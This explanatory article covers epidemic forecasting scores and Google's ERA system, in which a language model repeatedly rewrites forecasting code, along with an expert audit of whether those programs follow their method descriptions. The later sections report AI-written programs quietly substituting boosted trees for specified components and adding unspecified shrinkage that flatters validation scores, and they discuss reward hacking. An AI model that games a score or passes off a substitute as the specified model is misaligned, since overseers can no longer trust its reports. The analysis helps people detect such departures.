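# Language-model agents that search for forecasting models, and how to check that their code follows the specified design

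## Forecasting models, their scores, and what it means for code to follow a specification

Epidemic forecasting means predicting quantities such as hospital admissions for influenza or COVID-19, usually one to four weeks ahead. Health services use the forecasts to plan staffing, buy supplies and schedule elective surgery. For most of the field's history, people wrote the forecasting programs by hand. Researchers now also use language-model agents, in which a large language model writes a program, runs it, receives a score and revises the code, often hundreds of times.

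Such a search can start from a specification, a written description of the desired model. The score measures how close the forecasts came to what happened, but it is a poor indicator of whether the program implements the specified model. Agents sometimes substitute a simpler one. The internal structure of forecasting models helps explain how this can happen and why it matters even when the forecasts are good.

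### Statistical and mechanistic models

*Behind the Model*, a series of public explainers from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), sorts short-term forecasting methods into two broad categories. Statistical models learn patterns from past data without representing the process that produced the data. Mechanistic models, which CDC calls dynamic transmission models, represent that process with equations for who infects whom, how fast, and what happens to people after infection.

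The simplest statistical model is an autoregression, which predicts the next value as a weighted sum of recent values. A fitting procedure picks the weights that match past data best. For example, the fitted forecast might be 1.6 times this week's admissions minus 0.65 times last week's. After weeks of 160 and 200 admissions, the forecast is 1.6 × 200 − 0.65 × 160 = 216. Applying the rule again gives about 216 for the week after. The forecast levels off because the weights reflect the shape of earlier epidemics, although the rule has no terms for immunity, contact or infection.

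A renewal equation is mechanistic. Goldwasser, Tibshirani and Bilinski (2026), in *Fast, Frequentist Estimation of Epidemic Reproduction Numbers*, derive it in a few steps. Let x_t be the number of people who catch the disease on day t, and let w(t,k) be the average number of people infected on day t by each person who caught it k days earlier. Adding up over everyone's day of infection gives

$$x_t = \sum_{k>0} x_{t-k}\, w(t,k).$$

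The effective reproduction number R_t is the sum of w(t,k) over all k: the average number of infections one person would cause under the conditions of day t. Dividing w(t,k) by R_t leaves a set of shares g_k that add up to one, the generation interval distribution. It describes how long people have typically had the infection when they pass it on. If those shares stay the same over time, then

$$x_t = R_t \sum_{k>0} x_{t-k}\, g_k.$$

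Suppose 20% of transmission comes from people infected one day ago, 50% from those infected two days ago and 30% from those infected three days ago, and that the last three days brought 100, 120 and then 150 infections. The weighted sum is 0.2 × 150 + 0.5 × 120 + 0.3 × 100 = 120. With R_t at 1.25, the equation gives 150 new infections today; with R_t at 0.8, it gives 96. A forecaster who knows that schools closed yesterday can lower R_t, but the autoregression has no corresponding parameter to adjust.

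Nobody observes infections directly, so a working model needs more parts. In *Multi-pathogen situational assessment and forecasting of respiratory disease in Aotearoa New Zealand*, Plank, Young and colleagues (2026) describe a model they ran every week from May to October 2025. It passes infections through a delay distribution to get hospital admissions, with an average delay of 3.6 days for influenza and 6.3 for the COVID-19 virus. To forecast 28 days ahead, it also needs future values of R_t, which the team modelled as a smooth random curve that tends back towards 1. That curve is a statistical assumption inside a mechanistic model, so the two types overlap. A mechanistic specification also tends to have more parts than an autoregression, and a human or AI programmer can leave out any of them and still produce forecasts.

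### Quantile forecasts and the weighted interval score

Planners need to know how wrong an epidemic forecast might be, so forecasters report quantiles instead of a single number. The 0.9 quantile, for instance, is the value that forecasters think the outcome has a 90% chance of staying at or below. The usual format has 23 quantiles, consisting of the median and the two ends of 11 central intervals that range from 10% to 98%.

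The standard way to grade such a forecast is the weighted interval score (WIS), which Bracher, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format*, set out for the early COVID-19 forecasts. Lower is better. It starts from the score of one interval. If the interval runs from l to u and should contain the outcome y with probability 1 − α, then

$$\mathrm{IS}_\alpha = (u-l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(l-y)\,\mathbf{1}(y<l) + \frac{2}{\alpha}(y-u)\,\mathbf{1}(y>u).$$

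The symbol **1**(·) equals 1 when the condition in the brackets holds and 0 otherwise. So a forecaster pays for the width of the interval, and pays again if the outcome lands outside it, in proportion to the distance. The penalty is steeper for intervals that should almost never miss. The WIS combines K such intervals with the absolute error of the median m:

$$\mathrm{WIS} = \frac{1}{K+\tfrac12}\left(\tfrac12\,|y-m| + \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{\alpha_k}{2}\,\mathrm{IS}_{\alpha_k}\right).$$

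Suppose a forecast has a median of 100 and only two intervals, a 50% interval from 90 to 115 and a 90% interval from 70 to 140. The outcome is 150.

- The median contributes ½ × 50 = 25.
- The 50% interval (α = 0.5) scores 25 + 4 × 35 = 165, and its weight of 0.25 turns that into 41.25.
- The 90% interval (α = 0.1) scores 70 + 20 × 10 = 270, and its weight of 0.05 turns that into 13.5.

The total is 79.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 31.9. A wider forecast with the same median, but with intervals of 75 to 130 and 50 to 170, would have scored 25.9. If the outcome had been exactly 100, the narrow forecast would have scored better, with 3.9 against 7.9 for the wide one. Bracher and colleagues point out that the score is proper, meaning that forecasters have no incentive to misreport what they believe.

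*EpiFlow* (2026), a framework for forecasting from wastewater data, calls the WIS the de facto standard in the field, and *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026) still uses the same 11 intervals and weights. But the choice of score can change which forecast ranks best. Bracher and colleagues compare a forecast centred near 60 with a sharper one centred near 80, when the outcome is 190. The sharper forecast has the lower, and so better, WIS (87.8 against 103.9) because its quantiles lie closer to 190. The logarithmic score depends only on the probability a forecast gave to the exact outcome, and it ranks the other forecast higher. An agent told to minimise WIS will keep the forecast with the lower WIS, even when the logarithmic score ranks it worse.

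The score is also in the units of the data, here hospital admissions, so large states dominate an average across states unless the evaluators take logarithms of the forecasts and the observed counts before scoring.

### Forecast hubs and fair tests

A forecast hub is a public project that collects forecasts from many teams in one format, combines them and scores them. CDC started FluSight, its influenza challenge, in 2013 and has supported the COVID-19 Forecast Hub since March 2020. Its forecasting centre now coordinates the COVID-19 hub and one for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). *Flusion* (Ray, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes FluSight from a competitor's side. Every Wednesday, more than 20 teams typically submit forecasts for the current week and the next three. A full submission gives 23 quantiles for each of the four weeks in 53 locations (the 50 states, the District of Columbia,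 Puerto Rico and the nation as a whole), or 4,876 numbers.

The hub then combines all the submissions into a single forecast, called an ensemble. The COVID-19 hub takes the median across teams. If five teams put next week's admissions at 80, 95, 100, 110 and 300, the median is 100, while the mean is 137 because of one outlier. In *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths*, Ray (2022) judged an equally weighted median a good choice for public health use, although giving extra weight to teams with a stable record can also help. In *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, Hines, Mathis and colleagues (2026) reviewed ten seasons of submissions and found the FluSight ensemble among the top forecasts every year, which makes it a natural benchmark for a machine-written model.

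Comparing an agent's model with that yardstick requires care because the agent has tried so many models. Developers normally divide the data by date. Each program fits its parameters on the training data, the search compares programs on later validation data, and the winner is tested on data that neither step used. This final test is needed because the winner's validation score may partly reflect luck. Suppose 500 programs each have a true average WIS of 30 and an independent random error of about 1 on the validation weeks. The best validation score will be about 27, but the program that achieved it will average about 30 on new weeks. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software*, the paper on Google's forecasting-code search system ERA, Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues (2025) used six weeks for validation and the next three for testing, then moved the window forward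 through the season.

Even with a clean test set, prospective results deserve more trust than retrospective ones, for two reasons. A retrospective test uses outcomes that are already known, while in a prospective test forecasters submit before the outcome exists, as a hub requires. The first reason is that surveillance data change after publication. In New Zealand, officials added some hospital admissions late and reclassified others as unrelated to COVID-19, and Plank and colleagues did not know in advance how often or by how much. A retrospective test on the final figures leaves out that difficulty. Ray and colleagues kept it in when they re-ran parts of Flusion after the season, by using only the data they would have had at the time. Their model, which had won the 2023/24 challenge with a mean WIS of 29.6 against 35.5 for the ensemble, scored 30.2 in the re-run. The second reason is that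 a retrospective tester still knows how the season went, and a language model may have learned this from its training text.

### From a fixed menu to free-form code

Automated model selection is much older than language models. In a typical case, *A Comparative Analysis of Traditional and Deep Learning Time Series Architectures* (2025) lists 13 versions of ARIMA, a family of models that includes the autoregression, for US influenza A cases. It ranks them by the Akaike information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, and selects the one with the lowest value. Software can go through much longer lists in the same way. Someone still writes the list beforehand, and each model matches its label because it is generated from that label.

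A language-model agent has an advantage over a search through a fixed list of models, because it can invent input variables, combine methods that nobody had combined, or turn a paragraph of English into a working program. But the agent writes the name at the top of the file separately from the code underneath, and the scoring program reads only the forecasts, so there is no guarantee that the name describes the code.

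Implementation fidelity is the degree to which a program contains the structure its specification calls for, whatever its forecasting score. A small example is enough to show what that involves. One of the entries in the COVID-19 hub is UMass-ar6_pooled, and Aygün and colleagues reproduce the short public description that they gave to their system. It asks for an autoregression on six lags (the six most recent weekly values), after a fourth-root transform of the data, with coefficients shared across all locations and a separate variance for each location. As equations, with y for admissions, l for the location and t for the week:

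$$z_{l,t} = y_{l,t}^{1/4}, \qquad z_{l,t} = \sum_{j=1}^{6} a_j\, z_{l,t-j} + \varepsilon_{l,t}, \qquad \varepsilon_{l,t} \sim \mathrm{Normal}(0, \sigma_l^2).$$

The coefficients a_j have no subscript l because all states share them, while each state has its own variance σ_l². Flusion includes a similar model, with eight lags and a term for Christmas, and Ray and colleagues explain its design. They take the fourth root to even out the size of fluctuations between quiet and busy weeks. They share the coefficients to guard against overfitting when each state has only a season or so of usable data, and keep the variances separate because small states have noisier data than large ones. Sharing the coefficients also assumes that the dynamics are constant across states, as *Does Spatial Information Improve Influenza Forecasting?* (2024) notes of a pooled fit of this kind.

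A program that follows the description could have this core, in simplified Python:

```python
z = y ** 0.25                                # fourth root of admissions
lags, target, loc = stack_six_lags(z)        # rows from all locations together
a = least_squares(lags, target)              # one shared set of six coefficients
resid = target - lags @ a
sigma = {l: resid[loc == l].std() for l in locations}   # one spread per location
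```

ERA's version took a similar approach, using ordinary least squares on the lagged data and estimating variances from each location's residuals. The expert who inspected it judged that it followed the description. Ray and colleagues fitted a related model by Bayesian sampling. Either method is acceptable here because the description specifies the model's structure but not how to fit it.

It leaves other things open too. The hub wants 23 quantiles of admissions for several weeks ahead, while the equations give a normal distribution for the fourth root of admissions one week ahead. Any working program has to bridge that gap somehow, for example by simulation:

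```python
paths = simulate(a, sigma[l], last_six_weeks, n=10_000)   # normal errors, week by week
q = quantile(maximum(paths, 0) ** 4, levels)              # back to admissions
```

One of ERA's hybrid programs, which combined this model with a renewal-equation model, did much the same, and the inspector marked it as both following and innovating. Filling a gap in the specification doesn't violate it, but the added code can still be wrong. For example, without the `maximum`, a simulated value of −2 would become 16 admissions, because raising it to the fourth power makes it positive.

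Now take a program that keeps the first two lines of the core and then does this:

```python
model = {p: boosted_trees(lags, target, quantile=p) for p in levels}
q = {p: maximum(model[p].predict(last_six_weeks), 0) ** 4 for p in levels}
```

Boosted trees are a machine-learning method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. This program still has the six lags, the fourth root and the pooling of locations, so a quick search of the code would find most of the specification's terms. But the autoregression is gone, along with its coefficients a_j and variances σ_l². This is a substitution, meaning that a specified component has been replaced with a different one. Substitutes are usually simpler than the original. Boosted trees are mathematically more elaborate than the autoregression, but they are simpler to code because they take only one library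 call.

The program with the trees may well forecast better. When Ray and colleagues scored the parts of Flusion separately, boosted trees had a mean WIS of 30.3 and the autoregression had 39.5. Most of that advantage came from also training the trees on data from two older surveillance systems. When trained only on the hospital data that the autoregression used, the trees scored 41.5, slightly worse than the autoregression. So substituting trees for the autoregression could improve or worsen the score, and a good score cannot rule out that the substitution was made.

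### Why fidelity matters when the forecasts are good

The substitution may be harmless for a hospital manager who needs only next week's forecasts, but it causes problems when somebody uses the program for anything else.

One such use is finding out which ideas work. Hines and colleagues compared statistical, mechanistic, machine-learning and hybrid models over their ten seasons. No type was consistently best, although statistical models generally did better in the years when the target was doctor visits for influenza-like illness. Such a comparison depends on each model being labeled correctly. If an agent's "renewal equation" is actually a set of boosted trees, its score will be mistaken for evidence about renewal equations.

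Ensembles also depend on accurate model labels. CDC warns that when all the submitted models share an assumption, the ensemble inherits the bias. The UMass group has both a boosted-tree model and an autoregression in the COVID-19 hub, so replacing one with the other unannounced would leave the hub with two models of one kind and none of the other. In Flusion, the autoregression was the worst of three components, yet adding it to the main boosted-tree model improved the mean WIS from 30.3 to 29.9. Adding a second boosted-tree model, which on its own scored better than the autoregression, made the mean WIS slightly worse, at 30.4. These differences are tiny and come from a single season, so they illustrate the value of combining different kinds of model more than they prove it. A search that ranks candidates one at a time by score would still have discarded the more useful partner.

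New conditions are probably the more serious concern. A validation set covers only the recent past, so two programs can agree closely on it and diverge later. CDC notes that when a new variant appears, a model that explicitly accounts for it might beat the ensemble for a while. People choose mechanistic models partly for such situations, but a program loses this advantage if its code no longer implements the mechanism, even if nobody has noticed the change. Boosted trees have a known weakness in new conditions because their predictions can hardly go outside the range of outcomes in their training data. Ray and colleagues themselves caution that Flusion's reliance on a long record of seasonal influenza may hurt its performance in a pandemic.

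Health officials also interpret R_t directly. Infections are growing when it is above 1 and shrinking when it is below 1. Another instalment of CDC's *Behind the Model*, now archived, notes that R_t can never be observed, so there is no true value to check an estimate against. CDC tested its estimates partly on simulated epidemics, where the modellers had set R_t themselves. A bad forecast can be recognised within weeks, but no later data will directly show that a program has computed some convenient ratio of recent admissions and stored it as `R_t`. The program's forecasts may still be good. To detect the error, somebody has to read the code or run it on an epidemic whose R_t they already know.

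## Google's ERA: tree search over forecasting code

ERA, short for Empirical Research Assistance, is a Google system for writing programs that score well on a measurable task. A language model repeatedly rewrites a program, and a search algorithm chooses which earlier version to start from each time. The team released a preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published the paper in May 2026. Aygün and colleagues developed ERA on 16 Kaggle competitions, which rank data-science programs on public leaderboards, and then applied it to six scientific tasks. One was forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, where they could compare ERA's forecasts with those that expert teams had sent to the hub.

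### From prompt to scored program

A search starts with a prompt that describes the task, the data and the score. For COVID-19, the task is to write a Python function that takes past data and returns forecasts, and the prompt includes a placeholder that predicts the training average everywhere. The prompt also has a slot for a method description, which appears twice in the text. To imitate a hub model, Aygün and colleagues used the team's public summary as the specification, putting "Use a" or "Use an" in front of it. These summaries are usually a few sentences long. If the slot is empty, the language model can choose any kind of forecasting model.

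ERA then repeats five steps:

1. The search algorithm picks one earlier candidate.
2. The language model receives the prompt with that candidate's code and score, and writes a revised program.
3. A sandbox, which is an isolated computing environment, runs the new program.
4. The scoring code computes the program's average WIS over the validation weeks.
5. The new program joins the tree as a child of the one it revised, even if it is worse.

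Each COVID-19 search evaluated 2,000 candidates, although the team found that scores generally levelled off after 300 to 1,000. The search returns the candidate with the best validation score. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast and fairly cheap Google model, wrote the code in all the main experiments.

### How the search picks the next candidate

The obvious policy is to keep revising the best program so far, but this can get stuck when that program has no easy improvements left. ERA balances high scores against neglected candidates with a rule called PUCT, adapted from DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero. It revises the candidate u with the highest value of

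$$\mathrm{RankScore}_T(u) + c_{\text{puct}}\,\frac{1}{|T|}\,\frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{total}}}}{1+V(u)}.$$

Here T is the tree, with |T| candidates. V(u) is the visit count of candidate u, which starts at 1 and rises by 1 whenever the search adds a descendant. N_total is the sum of all visit counts. The first term depends on the candidate's rank, not its raw WIS, so the same constant c_puct can work for tasks with different units. Aygün and colleagues tuned c_puct on the Kaggle competitions and settled on 1.

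For a small illustration, suppose the rank score runs evenly from 0 for the worst candidate to 1 for the best. The tree holds 500 candidates and the visit counts add up to 10,000. The second term is then (1/500) × 100 / (1 + V), or 0.2 / (1 + V). Compare the best candidate, which already has 39 descendants, with one in 21st place that the language model has never revised:

| Candidate | Rank score | Visits | Second term | Total |
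|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best so far | 1.000 | 40 | 0.005 | 1.005 |
| 21st place | 0.960 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.060 |

Between these two, the search picks the candidate in 21st place. If the revision turns out badly, that candidate's visit count rises to 2 and its total falls to 1.027. The total is 1.010 after a second bad revision and 1.000 after a third, which puts the best candidate ahead again. These figures leave out the other candidates and the slight changes as the tree grows. AlphaZero works down from the root of its tree, whereas ERA compares every candidate at once and can return to a version from hundreds of steps earlier.

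The formula has no term for the method description, which affects the search only through the prompt. If a revision drops the renewal equation and lowers the WIS, PUCT will rank it above the version that follows the description, and many later revisions will start from it. The language model may put the equation back because the prompt still describes it, but doing so doesn't in itself improve a program's rank. Experts who later read the COVID-19 programs judged that most of them had followed their instructions. If they were right, it was because the language model followed the prompt, since the selection rule doesn't enforce the description.

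### What the search adds, and what it costs

A simpler alternative is to ask the model for many independent programs and keep the best one. Aygün and colleagues ran this comparison on an influenza forecasting task with five language models. The figures are validation WIS, and each is the best of three runs:

| Language model | Best independent attempt | ERA |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 106.55 | 93.07 |
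| Mistral Medium | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92.39 | 72.70 |

The paper reports 128 candidates for each ERA search and 1,000 for the independent attempts, so ERA may have outperformed them with far fewer candidates. Every model did better with search, but the gains varied widely, and the gain for Claude Sonnet 4.6 could easily be noise because scores typically vary by about one point from run to run. The choice of language model mattered at least as much as the search. GPT-5 without search beat Gemini 2.5 Flash with search by 15 points, which suggests that the main COVID-19 results understate what a later model could do.

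At the request of referees for *Nature*, Aygün and colleagues added a table of the average tokens (word fragments) and computing time used per candidate. A COVID-19 candidate used 9,607 input tokens and 3,392 output tokens, and ran for 1.2 minutes on an ordinary processor. At that rate, a search of 2,000 candidates uses about 19 million input tokens, 7 million output tokens and 40 hours of computing time, though it would finish much sooner if programs ran in parallel. The table doesn't include prices. Candidates for other tasks took far longer to score, averaging 53.3 minutes for the general time-series benchmark and 192.2 minutes on a graphics processor for predicting the brain activity of a zebrafish. Epidemic forecasting is well suited to this kind of search partly because its small datasets make candidates quick to score.

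### The 2024–25 COVID-19 season, replayed

For the main COVID-19 study, the team replayed the 2024–25 season. The task included no method description. The programs could use past hospital admissions and each jurisdiction's population, and they had to produce the hub's usual 23 quantiles for each of four weeks in 52 jurisdictions.

The team ran a new search for each of 14 successive periods. In the first, ERA compared candidate programs on forecasts dated 5 October to 9 November 2024, and the winning program then made the forecasts dated 16, 23 and 30 November. The windows moved forward by two weeks each time. The team repeated each search and kept the run with the best validation score. The paper uses the name "Google Retrospective" for the resulting sequence of 14 programs, each written for its own part of the season.

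Its average WIS was 26, against 29 for the hub's ensemble, an improvement of about 10%. It also beat the ensemble in most jurisdictions. This looks like a strong result, since very few human teams beat a hub ensemble over a whole season.

### Replicas, hybrids and machine-made ideas

ERA had no specification to follow in the main study, but it did in a second set of experiments. Aygün and colleagues picked eight models from the hub and had ERA write its own version of each from the public description. They chose models that covered every horizon, had more than 12 weeks of submissions, and could in principle run on past admissions alone.

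The descriptions vary widely in how much they specify. The UMass-gbqr description requires boosted trees that predict quantiles, with input variables that summarise recent activity, location, timing and horizon, and many different programs would satisfy it. The CEPH-Rtrend_covid description requires the program to smooth the weekly admissions, convert them to daily values, estimate R_t by a specified sampling method, project it forward with a drift that depends on current incidence, and put the result through a renewal equation.

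Six of the eight replicas scored better than the originals. The other two imitated models from Johns Hopkins University that had used outside data, which the replicas lacked. Each description left gaps that the search could fill with whatever lowered the WIS over six particular weeks, so the better scores don't show that ERA implemented the same six models more skilfully.

The team then combined the replicas in pairs. For each pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash read the best program from each search and explained how their principles differed. The team put that explanation in a new prompt, with an instruction to combine the best parts of both, and ran ERA again. Eight models make 28 pairs, but the main text reports on 26 hybrids, of which 11 beat both parents.

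Two other Google systems supplied further ideas: Deep Research, which searches the web and writes reports, and AI co-scientist, which proposes research hypotheses. People filtered the proposals, Gemini rewrote them in the format of the hub descriptions, and ERA turned them into programs. The supplement lists ten from Deep Research and four from AI co-scientist.

All of these strategies were tested on forecasts dated 5, 12 and 19 April 2025. Fourteen of the roughly 50 beat the hub ensemble: ten hybrids, two ideas from Deep Research, one from AI co-scientist and one replica. Nine of ERA's programs did worse than the hub's simple baseline forecast.

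The two most common components of the successful hybrids were UMass-ar6_pooled, a pooled autoregression, and CMU-climate_baseline, which takes its quantiles from the same time of year in earlier seasons. The best program combined the climate baseline with the renewal-equation model. Its average WIS was 11.63, against 12.85 for the ensemble. It had also come second on the validation weeks, so luck in the final test is unlikely to fully explain its score.

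Google Retrospective, the winner over the full season, scored 14.39 in these three weeks and lost to the ensemble. When a referee asked about this, the authors replied that they had chosen the three weeks blindly and happened to hit a poor stretch for that model (the exchange is in the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* released with the paper). That is plausible, but the 14 winners may equally have hit a good stretch. Three weeks is a very short trial. Each strategy made 624 forecasts in it (three dates, four horizons, 52 jurisdictions), but these depend heavily on each other because the epidemic tends to move in the same direction across many states at once.

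It was also a quiet one, as the ensemble's WIS was less than half its average for the season. Referee 7 had warned that in some phases of the epidemic a model can score well just by predicting a low constant value with little uncertainty, and had asked to see the forecasts plotted. The authors supplied the plots and described them as evidence that ERA's programs track non-linear changes. The referee found the plots helpful but saw roughly straight lines from the best hybrid and fairly flat ones from Google Retrospective, with intervals that were narrower than the ensemble's but still usually contained the outcome. Narrow intervals improve a model's WIS unless the outcome falls well outside them.

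### How fair was the comparison?

The hub teams submitted their forecasts live, using the figures hospitals had reported by that week. For ERA, Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the entire season. They acknowledge that this ignores any differences from the data available at the time.

Even small revisions can matter, because most forecasting models depend heavily on the latest value. The simple autoregression described earlier, with weights of 1.6 and −0.65, forecasts 216 admissions after weeks of 160 and 200. If hospitals had reported only 190 of those 200 by the deadline, the live forecast would have been 200, so a 5% error in one input would have lowered the forecast by 7%. Nobody has measured how much revisions helped ERA over the season, but they would have to explain a margin of only about 10%.

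The dates in the supplement suggest another advantage. A forecast dated 29 March covers the weeks ending 29 March and 5, 12 and 19 April. Aygün and colleagues list 29 March as the last validation date for the replicas and hybrids, with all four horizons, and 5 April as the first test date. The search therefore apparently ranked its candidates partly by how well they predicted the weeks ending 5, 12 and 19 April, which are also the targets of half the test forecasts. Choosing the winner this way could leak information about those weeks into the test, even if the programs did not see the outcomes when forecasting. A team choosing its model on 5 April would not have had that information. The 14 windows of the season-long study have the same layout. Ending validation three weeks earlier would have avoided the problem.

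The last test window in the season-long study runs to 31 May 2025, and even the three-week test includes forecasts for the week ending 10 May. Data from 1 May cannot contain those outcomes, so some of the scoring must have used a later release.

The replicas had another advantage over the originals, because ERA tried 2,000 versions of each and picked the one that did best on the six weeks just before the test. A hub team could in principle do the same, but a model it set up in the autumn and left alone would not have had this tuning. The six wins therefore partly reflect how recently the replicas were tuned.

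The ERA study is decent evidence that a search with a fairly weak language model can write forecasting code comparable to the best hub entries, but I would not read it as evidence that ERA would have beaten the ensemble in live forecasting. The ERA team told the referees that they were running a follow-up over the 2025–26 season for influenza, COVID-19 and RSV, with a single program for each disease, which is a much better test of live performance.

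### A general forecasting benchmark

GIFT-Eval is a public benchmark of 97 time-series forecasting tasks, with data from seven fields recorded at intervals from seconds to years. A model's score is the average error of its single-number forecasts divided by the average error of a "seasonal naive" forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier. If the naive forecast misses by 10 on average and the model misses by 7, the model scores 0.7.

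Aygün and colleagues used ERA on the benchmark in two ways. In the first, they ran a separate search of 300 candidates for each task except the five largest, which they skipped to save compute. They entered a naive baseline's score for those five, which probably made the overall score slightly worse. That score was 0.671 (lower is better), just ahead of the best existing entries on the leaderboard of 18 May 2025, at 0.679 and 0.680.

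In the second, the team wanted a single program for every task, written with only basic Python libraries. The program subtracts one component of a series after another (level, trend, seasonal cycle, calendar and holiday effects, recent errors) and adds up the forecasts for each. It has eight preset configurations and uses validation data to choose one for each task. This unified solution scored 0.734, behind four of the 30 existing entries. It was developed with some human guidance. The score after the first search was 0.82, and it improved to 0.77 after the team allowed more configurations and advised the model to use a library of public holidays. A final search of 500 candidates lowered it to 0.734.

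These rankings are from May 2025. The benchmark's maintainers corrected the data and scoring that July and changed the categories in August, so later scores are not directly comparable. The ERA team decided not to submit to the live leaderboard, so ERA has no official place on it.

GIFT-Eval has no specification for the programs to depart from, but the results suggest what kinds of model a search produces when it is free to use any. Aygün and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the 92 winning programs by type, and boosted trees were prominent, along with ensembles and methods that split a series into components. If an unrestricted search tends to produce boosted trees, they are also a likely substitute when a specification requires something harder.

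### The referees and the authors

The *Peer Review File* covers two rounds, with replies from February and April 2026. Most referees were impressed by the range of the results. Their objections mainly concern what the results prove.

Referee 1 pointed out that five of the six tasks were predictive modelling and said the paper showed good engineering rather than scientific discovery. The authors agreed about the tasks but answered that the system can do more, citing newer work in which it derived an exact formula for the gravitational radiation of cosmic strings and recovered the mechanism of a simulated zebrafish circuit. The referee replied that preprints were not enough to support such broad claims, and still declined the paper in the second round. The authors then changed "superhuman" performance to "expert-level" and a "revolutionary" acceleration of science to "significant". The final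 text explicitly distinguishes optimising predictive models from genuine discovery.

Referee 3 complained that the paper contained little about failures. The authors promised a section called "Limitations and Failure Modes" to cover searches that stall and scores that reward the wrong thing, but the discussion in the revised preprint has no section of that name. At Referee 7's request, the authors did show some failures, including the nine COVID-19 programs that performed worse than the baseline.

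Referee 1 said that the GIFT-Eval comparison left out several strong recent models and that the abstract "falsely" presented ERA as the state of the art in time-series forecasting. The authors defended using the old benchmark snapshot because the benchmark had since changed and a newer Gemini model might have been trained on the test data or published solutions. The referee also wanted a score for whole probability distributions, but the authors said this would have required a new search because ERA's programs produced only point forecasts. They removed the state-of-the-art claim from the abstract only after the referee objected again. I think the referee was right about the claim, and the May 2025 result is still informative without it.

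The dispute about code was never fully settled. The first submission included the programs that ERA had written but not ERA itself. The authors then released a reference implementation of the tree search. Referee 4 got its basic example to run after changing one line, and Referee 7, who had not run it, thought it looked sufficient. Referee 6 called it inadequate because it lacked the parts needed to reproduce the experiments: the way the system builds its prompts, the sandbox and scoring code, the procedure for making hybrids and the settings for each task. In their April letter, the authors told Referee 1 that they had submitted a runnable package with examples, but they did not respond to Referee 6 there. Outsiders can read the winning programs and write a similar search, but they may struggle to repeat the published one.

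Referee 5 raised reward hacking, the risk that a system raises its score in ways that defeat the purpose of the score. The authors agreed that this is a real danger and replied that a person has to examine the code. They said they had done so for the examples in the paper, and that reading such a program takes far less time than inventing it. They also said they had kept the test results separate from the search. That separation is a good defence against overfitting but does little against substitution, for which the authors rely entirely on people reading the code.

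## The expert audit of ERA's COVID-19 forecasting programs

Aygün and colleagues published the results of their code reading as a four-page table in the supplement to the *Nature* paper. Each COVID-19 program has one row, with a verdict and usually a short note. The table has no totals, but counting the rows gives this:

| Source of the idea | Follow | Follow + Innovate | Partially Follow | Does not Follow | Total |
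|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replicas of hub models | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Hybrids of two replicas | 25 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 28 |
| Deep Research | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| AI co-scientist | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Season-long search | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **40** | **6** | **4** | **1** | **51** |

The season-long search had no method description, so its program could not be checked against one. Of the other 50 programs, 45 (90%) passed. That is a high rate for a search that ranks programs only by their forecasts, but it depends a lot on what the inspectors were willing to accept.

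### The eight replicas

All eight replicas passed, including some with demanding specifications, so Gemini 2.5 Flash could evidently write complicated models in this setting. The description of JHU_CSSE-CSSE_Ensemble, from Johns Hopkins University, specifies forecasts at three levels: exponential smoothing for each state, a recurrent neural network for each group of states with similar past epidemics, and another network for the whole country. The program must then weight the three by their recent accuracy. The inspectors found all of these parts in ERA's version. They also found both neural networks specified for OHT_JHU-nbxd, one to process the inputs and one to produce the forecast.

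The experts rated two replicas "Follow + Innovate", which doesn't always mean the code is faithful to the description. ERA's version of CMU-climate_baseline computes its seasonal quantiles as specified, but then adds a "smoothing factor" that isn't in the description and pulls the forecasts towards zero. Earlier seasons had more COVID-19 admissions than early 2025, so shrinking the forecasts probably improved the validation score. In an unusually bad season, shrinking would make the forecasts worse.

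The replica of UM-DeepOutbreak has a clearer departure, although its verdict is a plain "Follow". Its description asks for a neural network with adaptive conformal inference, a way of setting the width of forecast intervals from the model's own errors. If α is the intended miss rate and α_t is the rate the program aims for in week t, the basic rule is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \gamma\,(\alpha - \mathrm{miss}_t),$$

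where miss_t is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.10 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the aim from 0.10 to 0.055, so the next interval is a 94.5% interval instead of a 90% one. A hit raises the aim only to 0.105. The intervals therefore widen quickly when the epidemic changes and the model starts to miss.

According to the inspectors' note, ERA's program uses split conformal prediction on a recent time window. This simpler method holds back some recent weeks, measures the forecast errors on them, and makes the interval wide enough to have covered the required share of the outcomes in those weeks. Using recent weeks lets it adapt somewhat, but the feedback rule appears to be missing.

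### The four AI co-scientist ideas

None of the four ideas from AI co-scientist was implemented fully as described. In each case, the inspectors found that the code used LightGBM, a library for boosted trees, where the description specified something else.

| Idea | Verdict | What the inspectors found |
|---|---|---|
| STGNN-AgACI | Does not Follow | A LightGBM autoregression, with simpler post-processing in place of the AgACI stage |
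| MAPS | Partially Follow | The three-stage ensemble, but with LightGBM in place of its four core models |
| HGPC | Partially Follow | LightGBM quantile regression, with engineered features in place of the complex stages |
| HQE | Partially Follow | The specified layers, but with LightGBM in place of the suggested Prophet and TBATS models |

STGNN usually stands for spatio-temporal graph neural network, a model that learns how activity in one place affects linked places over time. AgACI runs several adaptive conformal rules with different values of γ and gives more weight to those that have worked best. ERA's program has neither, so it keeps little of the idea beyond forecasting quantiles from past values.

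MAPS kept more of its structure. Its description calls for a graph network, a temporal convolutional network (which applies learned filters along a time series), a Gaussian process and an ordinary neural network. ERA instead used LightGBM models with engineered features, which are input columns calculated in advance. For example, a program might give LightGBM's decision trees some spatial information by including last week's average admissions in neighbouring states. The programmer then decides beforehand which states are relevant to each other, whereas a graph network would have learned this from the data.

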